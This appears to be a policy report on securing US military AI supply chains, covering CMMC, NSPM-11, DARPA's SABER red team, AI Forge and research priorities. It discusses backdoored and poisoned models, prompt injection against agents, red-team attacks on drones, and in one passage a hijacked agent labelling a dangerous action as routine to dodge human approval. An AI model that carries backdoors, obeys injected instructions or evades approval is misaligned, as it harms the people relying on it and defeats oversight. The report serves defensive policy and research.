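The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly announced the section 1512 policy or the section 1513 framework by 5 December 2026. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published three weeks before the August report was due, described the report as still owed. The Pentagon may have sent the report and the progress update to Congress privately.

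The Pentagon has issued narrower rules in an instruction on software development, which took effect on 8 September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect security or safety. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, which is close to an AI bill of materials. For proprietary software, they may use only AI tools developed to the requirements in the Tailoring Guide, so the otherwise advisory guide is binding for this purpose. The instruction covers AI that helps to write software and does not cover, for example, the recognition model on a drone.

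In October the Pentagon issued standard contract language on "unbiased" language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors must respond within 15 business days to written notice from the Pentagon of an answer that seems to break the rules on accuracy and ideological neutrality. The language came ten months after the White House budget office ordered such terms, so the Pentagon can put AI requirements into contracts within a year when they are a priority. Lyskawa (2026) warns in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and deter smaller companies. The Pentagon could add security terms in the same way, although a training set is harder to check than a chatbot's answer.

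### The slow start of CMMC

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build on its existing frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). This programme checks whether contractors follow the security rules already in their contracts. Level 1 covers basic contract information and requires a yearly self-assessment against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and requires a self-assessment or an outside assessment against 110 requirements every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements and an assessment by government staff.

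| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | Congress orders a framework for contractors' cybersecurity |
| 2020 | The Pentagon sets up CMMC with five levels |
| November 2021 | After complaints about cost and complexity, it announces a version with three |
| October 2024 | It completes the main rule |
| 10 November 2025 | Phase 1 brings self-assessments into new contracts |
| 13 July 2026 | The Pentagon suspends Phase 2, which would have required outside assessments from November, and all later phases |

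Nearly six years passed between the law and the first contracts. At that pace, section 1513 requirements would appear in contracts in late 2031. This could happen sooner because much of the system for implementing them already exists, but that system is under review.

The Pentagon blamed the suspension on excessive costs and a severe shortage of assessors, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements and Launches Review* (2026). Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a chronology by a compliance vendor, reports more than 120,000 affected small businesses and roughly 100 approved assessment firms. If all those businesses needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have to do about 400 a year. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had not documented how it would deal with a shortage.

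The same chronology cites US Small Business Administration estimates of about $593,800 for third-party certification and $388,600 for a self-assessment. By these estimates, a self-assessment still costs about two-thirds as much as certification, because firms must meet and document the requirements either way. Costs vary widely. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, or nearly $40,000 per employee (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

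Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants a more dynamic system that relies less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This criticism is fair, especially for AI, since a supplier can retrain a model the day after an assessment. But a self-assessment also covers only a single point in time, and no independent assessor checks it.

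The Pentagon received over 1,100 responses from industry, and more than half supported the pause. Its task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force at the November hearing.

### How a rule would reach a labelling firm

The drone's sample bill of materials included a small subcontractor that labels training images. If section 1513 followed the route of CMMC, a requirement would reach that firm in four steps:

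1. The Pentagon writes the framework and amends DFARS, normally after public comment.
2. The officials buying the drone choose a security level, and a contracting officer puts it in the call for bids.
3. The drone maker accepts the clause and passes it on to the main labelling firm, which passes it on to the subcontractor.
4. The subcontractor assesses itself or hires an assessor, corrects any faults and confirms every year that it still complies.

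The third step depends on how the Pentagon writes the clause. Section 1513 applies to companies that have a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon, and the subcontractor has an agreement only with another labelling firm. Unless the new clause requires each company to pass the duty down to its subcontractors, the duty will not reach the people who label the tanks.

CMMC would also give this firm little protection against a bribed labeller, because its 110 requirements mainly protect sensitive information from disclosure. Many of the Tailoring Guide's controls have the same limitation. Some of the firm's photographs may not count as controlled information. Extending CMMC to require labelling records and double-labelled samples would be useful.

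These checks could cost less than securing a whole company. Witnesses at the November hearing proposed secure online environments where suppliers could work on sensitive data without building their own systems. If the drone maker provided one, it could control access and log every label. The small firm would still have to vet its staff and protect their accounts, but it would not have to secure a separate store of images.

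An expensive rule could make the drone less secure by driving suppliers away. Some small suppliers were already reconsidering defence work because of compliance costs and long waits for audits, according to *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, a Reuters report published by CNA. If a specialist labelling firm left, the drone maker might turn to public images whose labels nobody had checked.

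Large contractors can impose their own requirements whatever the Pentagon decides. In April, L3Harris Missile Solutions asked certain suppliers, including small and foreign firms, for proof of certification by 30 July. In a Redspin survey described in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, only 23.3% of prime contractors (those that deal directly with the Pentagon) said they were relaxing their Phase 2 demands. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so it has an interest in showing continued demand.

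### Penalties for false assurances

As long as the Pentagon relies on self-assessments, the threat of a lawsuit is one of the main reasons for contractors to report honestly. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover money from contractors that knowingly submit false claims for payment. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with the aerospace firms ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists allegations of missing security plans, unsuitable cloud storage and inaccurate assessments. The government did not allege a specific cyberattack or data breach.

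This makes the Act useful against hidden weaknesses, because the government does not have to wait for an enemy to exploit them. But the settlement came almost nine years after the alleged conduct at ILC began in January 2018. The Act also punishes firms for misleading the buyer rather than for supplying a poor model, and a firm that honestly reports weak label checks has made no false claim.

### NSPM-11 and control over fielded systems

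On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, including from distillation. The government could share intelligence, run joint red-team exercises, help to vet staff and support research that companies cannot do alone. Vetting may be the most valuable offer, because private firms have little access to the records that would reveal a foreign agent. However, the partnerships are voluntary, and rivals will still want to copy the models of companies that decline.

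The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may do this through contract clauses "or other means". They will need both, because a supplier that runs the model in its own data centre could still switch it off in breach of contract. To prevent this, the government would need the weights on its own computers, control over which updates are installed, and staff who can run the model without the supplier's help. The government would also have to protect the extra copy of the weights from theft.

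Agencies can work towards meeting the clause against adversaries, but they cannot certify that they have met it, because contracts do not bind adversaries and no current test can prove that a model has no backdoor. The approval rule could even help an attacker if it delayed an urgent security fix. To avoid this, a contract could set officials a deadline, such as one day, to approve or reject each fix.

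The clause is less clear about limits that a supplier has disclosed, which were the issue in the Anthropic dispute. A model that has refused certain tasks since delivery has not changed, but its refusal might still count as preventing use. This matters to suppliers because the memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Exceptions may last no more than a year.

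Agencies also had until 3 October to write baseline AI security practices and standard test methods. Both had to go through White House review before publication, so the lack of a published version does not mean that agencies missed the deadline. The baseline practices will overlap with the section 1512 policy and the section 1513 framework. Unless the Pentagon aligns the three, a small supplier may have to work out which one governs its contract.

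### The January strategy and the case for speed

Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 treats delay as the greater risk and contains the line "speed wins". Its emphasis differs from that of NSPM-11 in degree, because the memorandum also demands rapid adoption. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as an attempt to accelerate adoption and enforce accountability at once, two goals that have usually traded off against each other.

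A strong argument for adopting AI quickly is that delay kills people too. A missile launcher that analysts overlook because they have no AI model is as dangerous as one that a poisoned model misses. Traditional purchasing is also far too slow for software. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which the US Air Force conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. Security rules written at the start of such a programme would describe attacks that enemies had long abandoned by the time the aircraft arrived. Heavy requirements also favour large suppliers, and with fewer suppliers the Pentagon becomes more dependent on each one.

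Assurance matters because many users share one model. A hidden fault in Maven, for example, would expose all its users at once. Control is also much easier to arrange before a contract is signed than afterwards, as the Pentagon's dependence on Claude showed.

The January strategy's pace conflicts with NSPM-11's controls more over testing than over contract terms. Lawyers need some time to settle who holds the signing keys, how long a supplier must keep a service running and who must approve an update, but this need not delay delivery. Field trials and outside certification can take months. The Pentagon could therefore keep the strategy's pace and still adopt most of the controls. It would have to accept significant delays mainly for systems that can kill without a person's approval or that many units share.

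### Requirements a supplier can meet

Goussac and Boulanin, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, examine how states are speeding up purchases of military AI, with case studies of Ukraine, the United States and Britain. They argue that a state can use purchasing to turn general principles into duties, but only if officials design the process to do so. They drew on published documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and found it hard to establish how states apply their commitments on responsible AI under the faster procedures.

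They recommend that officials write "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before inviting bids, and publish what they expect on error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing. A drone contract that asks for "robustness against deception" is hard to test. A better contract might require the model to find 90% of vehicles under standard camouflage netting from 100 metres, with no more than five false alarms per 100 images, on images the supplier has never seen. The armed force could publish the test method but keep the images and exact limits secret, so that an enemy does not learn which conditions the model handles worst.

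European law leaves much of the regulation of defence AI to national defence ministries, because the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Canada launched a three-level cybersecurity certification for defence suppliers in 2025. A British or Canadian firm that sells parts to an American contractor may also have to meet American rules. If allies agreed on what evidence to accept, the firm would not have to prove the same thing several times.

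Ukraine relies more on quick feedback from users. Its Brave1 online marketplace lets military units choose drones directly from manufacturers, and a unit can stop ordering a model that Russian jamming or camouflage defeats. This rewards suppliers that adapt quickly, but it works only for failures that users can see, so units would keep giving a backdoored drone good reviews until the enemy triggered the backdoor.

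### Comparing the instruments

The entries in this table are partly inferences from the cases above.

| Instrument | Who pays | What someone checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Suppliers that choose to follow it | Nothing, unless a buyer asks | Suppliers under pressure ignore it |
| Contract terms | The buyer, through the price; a small supplier if the price is fixed | Whatever the contract names | Vague wording; too few experts to check; no hold on free software |
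| Certification | The supplier first, then the buyer through higher prices | The supplier's practices at the time of assessment | Too few assessors; outdated certificates; small firms leave |
| Liability | The supplier at fault, or its insurer | Records and statements, usually years later | Cause is hard to prove; a small firm cannot pay |
| Government-run development | Taxpayers | Potentially all the data, code and weights | Staff shortages; older technology; the government's own insiders |

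For most of the drone's suppliers, specific contract terms seem the best starting point. They can cover the integrity of labels and the control of updates, which CMMC does not, and the Pentagon can introduce them one contract at a time. Certification is easier to justify for a company that holds data or models for many programmes than for a five-person firm that works on one, because a single assessment of that company protects all its programmes.

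Liability could in principle correct the mismatch in the opening example by making the supplier pay for the military's loss. But a labelling firm with $1 million in assets cannot pay for $50 million in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $50 million loss than a $1 million one. The government would also have to show that bad labels, rather than snow or an operator's mistake, caused the failure. Compulsory insurance would make more money available for damages, but insurers have little data to set premiums.

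NSPM-11 allows agencies to build their own AI where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. An armed force could realistically build a small recognition model, since it already owns much of the footage and could keep the labelling in-house. A leading language model would be much harder, because it can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and needs specialists whom private laboratories pay far more than the government does. A government laboratory would also face deadlines and could employ a dishonest labeller, so someone outside it would still have to test its models.

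## Choosing research priorities

A contract can only require evidence that suppliers know how to produce. For example, no supplier can yet prove that a large language model has no backdoor, or say how often a painted vehicle will fool a drone's camera in battle. Research could fill some of these gaps, but public money cannot cover them all.

### A test for public money

Whether a government should pay for a project depends on how likely the attack is, how much harm it would do, how much of that harm research could prevent, and whether industry will do the work anyway. Multiplying these gives a rough value to compare with the project's cost:

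> value = p × H × r × (1 − s)

Here p is the chance that an enemy succeeds with this kind of attack in the next ten years, H is the harm if that happens, r is the share of the harm that the research would prevent, and s is the chance that industry will produce the same result in time without public money.

Attacks using physical patches are likely, since Russian crews already paint trucks to confuse drones, but a pattern that works usually hides only a few vehicles. Defences have improved slowly, and civilian firms have little reason to work on them because few need to recognise camouflaged armour from the air.

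A backdoor in a large model is less likely, since there is no public evidence of one in a military system, but it could affect every user of a system like Maven at once. TrojAI's final report still treats backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, so r is low. The companies that make these models have their own reasons to look for backdoors, but a buyer without the training data needs independent tools.

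The figures below are guesses, chosen to show how the test works.

| | Robustness against patches | Backdoor detection in large models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful attack (p) | 80% | 5% |
| Harm (H) | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Share that research would prevent (r) | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that industry does it anyway (s) | 20% | 50% |
| Value | $25.6 million | $25 million |

The two projects have almost equal estimated values, but a different guess would change that. The second project is worth $5 million if the chance of a successful backdoor attack is 1%, and $100 million if the chance is 20%. The value of patch research rises from $6.4 million to $64 million as r increases from 5% to 50%.

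A field trial could narrow the range of estimates for patches within a year or two. The chance of a backdoor attack is much harder to estimate, because a state that has planted a backdoor will keep it secret. Scans of models already in service would provide some evidence, so a better detector would also help governments judge how much more to spend on detectors.

### SABER

In March 2025, DARPA called for proposals to build a red team that can attack battlefield AI in realistic conditions, with tools and procedures that other teams can copy. The call, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains that most earlier research gave attackers the model's weights and near-perfect control of its inputs. SABER's red team gets no passwords, weights or ready-made backdoors. It can combine printed patterns, hacking and jamming, for instance by stealing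 the weights and using them to design a pattern.

The programme has two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle that has cameras, radar and laser ranging. In the other, it tries to make autonomous drones fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise contains four experiments lasting a week each, and the first uses only existing methods, to set a baseline. The programme does not cover language models.

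DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

> effectiveness = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The three θ (theta) values set how much each factor counts. The target is a 40% improvement on the baseline by the end of each exercise.

A red team could meet that target without doing any more damage. Suppose the three factors count equally, the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed, and time and cost both score 0.6. The effectiveness is then 1.5, and the target is 2.1. Cutting the time and cost scores by about half would reach the target, even if the vehicle still kept 80% of its speed. A faster, cheaper attack helps an enemy, but a commander also needs to know P by itself.

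Three contracts are public, together worth about $12.6 million. BAE Systems' contract is worth up to $3.9 million, runs from February 2026 to January 2028 and drew 51 bids, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE030*. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract for work on physical attacks and field tests. An award notice on BidPulsar lists $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. DARPA may award more contracts, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

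If the 24-month schedule began with BAE's contract, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise ends in November 2027. Three of the first four experiments should therefore be over. DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026, and it may never publish the most useful ones because some of the work is secret.

It is also unclear who will run the red team after DARPA. In a 2025 presentation with the same title as the call for proposals, Bastian, the programme's manager, said no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams and the teams had no suitable place to train. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists DOT&E among SABER's partners, but that office has lost most of its authorised civilian posts.

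### AI Forge

DARPA and the US National Science Foundation launched AI Forge with a centre at NIST in June 2026 to fund university research. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out problems in three areas: understanding why models behave as they do, controlling them, and making them resistant to attack. Universities are due to get access to the computing power and models of leading AI companies. Griffin's *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (2026) reports 15 research challenges and funding of $750,000 to $3 million per project.

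Several of the challenges correspond to gaps in military AI security. One is to diagnose, without access to the model's weights, a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions. Another is to record which parts of a system people wrote and which AI wrote, and to automatically compare how successive versions behave.

DARPA argues that industry underfunds such problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. This is less convincing for problems that also affect paying customers, which is why Anthropic helped to run the 250-document study and Google researchers worked on the two-model defence against prompt injection. It is more convincing for recognition models, which get less attention. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was testing generative AI but not "classic machine learning" in battlefield systems.

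AI Forge had produced a research agenda by late summer. In August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* showed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes.

### Britain and other allies

The British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024. UKAuthority's *Government sets up Laboratory for AI Security Research* reports that the laboratory had initial funding of £8.22 million, about $10 million at the time, and that the government invited industry to add more. Its partners include universities and the intelligence agency GCHQ. The University of Oxford planned to start with ten doctoral students.

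LASR supports companies as well as academics, starting in 2025 with a programme for small and medium-sized British firms (LASR, 2024). In 2026 it invited applications on AI agents and computing infrastructure, due by early March, and on supply chains, due by mid-July. This spreads a small budget over civilian and military problems, which makes sense where both sectors use the same models and software. It does less for problems that only armed forces have, such as a drone failing to recognise a camouflaged tank.

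The main LASR-funded publication on supply chains is the March 2026 study by Plexal and GCSCC. It maps the weak points and proposes a common vocabulary for them, but does not test any defences. The students' research will take longer to appear. According to the UK Government, Britain's AI Security Institute also opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers in March 2025, covering subjects such as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems.

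NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for a network of test centres across the alliance. According to TechRound, LASR has invited cooperation from NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). The European Defence Fund has supported FaRADAI, a project on robust AI that can learn from little data.

The closest allied precedent for SABER is a 2023 trial under AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Australian teams used jamming, lasers and false navigation signals against British and American robotic vehicles. The three governments publicised the trial but do not appear to have released failure rates. None of this allied work seems to have produced a public comparison of defences on the scale of TrojAI's.

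### AI security in the budget

Neither the Pentagon nor Britain's Ministry of Defence appears to publish a total for AI security. The table lists the known research programmes alongside some broader figures.

| Spending | Amount | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SABER's three known contracts | About $12.6 million over two years | Omits the government's own test teams |
| LASR's initial funding | £8.22 million | Includes civilian AI |
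| Pentagon AI budget | About $13 billion | Secondary source; unclear what counts as AI |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure, 2027 request | $4.2 billion | No breakdown; may include security |
| US drones and counter-drone technology, 2027 request | Over $74 billion | Includes much more than AI |
| British military AI sector, 2023 | About £285 million | Estimated size of an industry, not government spending |

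The $13 billion figure comes from Granted AI's *Pentagon AI Budget Hits $13 Billion*, a guide for grant applicants. If that figure is roughly right, SABER's known contracts cost about $1 a year for every $2,000 in the AI budget. The total share spent on security is larger, because ordinary programmes also fund encryption, testing and access controls. At that ratio, the Pentagon could still multiply SABER's budget several times without noticeably slowing its purchases of AI.

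The drone figure comes from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request*. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* points out that the public document does not break down that sum or name the agency that will spend it.

Secret spending could alter this assessment. Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) lists a 2026 request of $974 million for one DARPA project, which HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* links to classified programmes. If just 1% of that money went to AI security, it would exceed the yearly cost of SABER's known contracts.

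The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) requests $2.14 billion for basic research in 2027, down from $2.40 billion in 2026, a cut of about 11%. This could hurt work that still needs new ideas, such as detecting backdoors in large models.

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) cites the £285 million estimate and a forecast of £1.2 billion by 2028. It also quotes an academic's view that Britain invests about twice as much in defence AI as France and Germany. None of these figures shows how much goes to security.

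### A ranking of candidates

This ranking applies the four questions to public research money only. An important measure may rank low because industry or ordinary contracts can provide it. The milestones are proposals, not official targets.

| Rank | Candidate | Missing result | Measurable milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Realistic field tests | How often patterns and decoys defeat a current military drone | Publish detection rates for full-size vehicles from 100 passes at each of five distances, with the pattern, with a plain decal and with neither |
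| 2 | Safe fallback | How much of a mission a unit can complete after losing its model without warning | In surprise trials, units switch within five minutes and complete 70% of their usual tasks |
| 3 | Forensics | Whether investigators can tell an attack from a fault | In 100 staged failures, half of them attacks, investigators identify 90% correctly within 72 hours |
| 4 | Agents that resist injected instructions | A low failure rate on military documents against attackers who adapt | No forbidden action in 3,000 attacks, while the agent completes 90% of its normal tasks |
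| 5 | Backdoor detection | A detector for large models that works on unfamiliar and unreliable triggers | On 500 secret models, catch 80% of those with backdoors and wrongly flag at most 1% of the clean ones |
| 6 | Provenance tools | Records that survive fine-tuning, compression and AI-written data | Trace a planted batch of bad labels through five suppliers to every affected model within a day |
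| 7 | Secure hardware | How long a captured device can protect its weights | An expert laboratory fails to extract the weights from any of 20 devices in 90 days |

Field tests come first because their results affect most of the other choices. With 100 passes at each distance, testers could estimate a detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. If patches mostly fail beyond 60 metres, governments can spend less on defending large aircraft against them and more on defending small attack drones.

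Research on fallback methods and forensics ranks high because both help with ordinary faults as well as attacks. Developing ways to work without an AI model is justified even if nobody knows how often enemies poison models. This research is also a priority because companies have little reason to study how a platoon copes when their product fails.

Prompt injection may be the most urgent problem in daily use, but companies will fund much of the work on it to meet commercial demand. Public money should go to the part they are likely to neglect, such as making agents follow a genuine operations order and ignore a forged one. If the 3,000 attacks were independent, resisting all of them would put the true failure rate below about one in 1,000.

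Backdoor detection would become a higher priority if investigators found a real backdoor in a military model. The milestone sets a low limit on false alarms because backdoors are probably rare.

Provenance tools rank sixth because signatures, hashes and bills of materials already exist and mainly need buyers who insist on them. Secure hardware ranks last because chipmakers have customers who will pay for it and new designs take years. An armed force that expects to lose many drones might reasonably rank it higher.

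### New science or basic cyber hygiene

Some specialists would spend additional funding on passwords, software updates and network monitoring. Smith and Ingram consider breaking into the systems around a model more practical than many mathematical attacks on it, and Plexal and GCSCC want organisations to adapt their existing cyber practice to AI. DARPA's AI Forge report emphasises failures that server updates don't address, in which developers specify a goal badly or a model learns the wrong one.

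The two camps are partly arguing about different budgets. Basic hygiene is a running cost that every network owner should already be paying. Its methods are well known, so research adds little to them, but research can find out which ones stop the most attacks on AI. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that past work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected sensors, data links and the rest of the system.

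SABER will resolve only part of this question. Its red team is allowed to hack into a vehicle to change the model's weights, but not to take over the steering directly, so the exercises cannot show whether an enemy would do better to ignore the AI. DARPA could find out by giving an ordinary hacking team the same vehicle, time and money, and comparing the damage each team does.

### Secret or open research

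SABER tests systems that could enter service within one to three years, so a public list of successful attacks would help an enemy. Secrecy also limits who can take part. A lead contractor on SABER must be a US organisation with at least three managers cleared to SECRET level. Many university groups would struggle to meet that condition, and allied laboratories cannot lead. In Britain, the Defence Committee lists difficulty getting security clearance as one of the barriers that keep smaller companies out of defence work.

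Open research lets outsiders find mistakes. Hartnett and colleagues published enough about the Jeep trial for readers to see that the patches were far too small. If the trial had been secret, officials might have read only that patches do not work. AI Forge leans towards openness. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* reports that participants are expected to share their results with each other, preferably under open-source licences.

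SABER could publish its test methods, the number of trials and the success rate for each broad type of attack, while keeping system names and working attack patterns secret. TrojAI's testers did much the same with their models. Publishing these results would still help an enemy choose which types of attack to pursue, but it would also show allies and suppliers, who have almost no field data at present, which defences to build.

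### Robust models or systems that tolerate failure

AI Forge has challenges on both sides of this dispute. In one, it criticises "brittle system-level guardrails" and seeks models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help. In another, it assumes that an agent may be untrustworthy and seeks a sandbox, a closed software environment that limits what the agent can do, whatever it decides.

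The evidence so far favours putting most near-term spending into systems that can tolerate model failures. In the April 2026 tests of language models, the only defence that held was ordinary code that checked the output. Certificates for image models still cover only small changes to the image. A cheap second safeguard can also prevent many failures. If an attack makes a drone's model fail 10% of the time and a different kind of sensor catches 80% of those failures, the system fails only 2% of the time. Without the second sensor, researchers would have to cut the model's failure rate to a fifth to get the same result.

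Safeguards can also slow work down. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, an hour's work would take more than eight hours to review. DARPA suggests requiring immediate approval only for high-stakes actions. If those make up 2% of the total, reviewing them would take ten minutes. Software outside the agent has to decide which actions are high-stakes, because a hijacked agent could label a dangerous action as routine.

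Robust models matter most where no independent check is available. A small drone may have one camera, no radio link and a few seconds to decide. An officer may read only an AI staff assistant's summary of a report. Research on the models themselves should concentrate on such cases. Until it produces results, commanders can restrict what a drone may attack without a person's approval.
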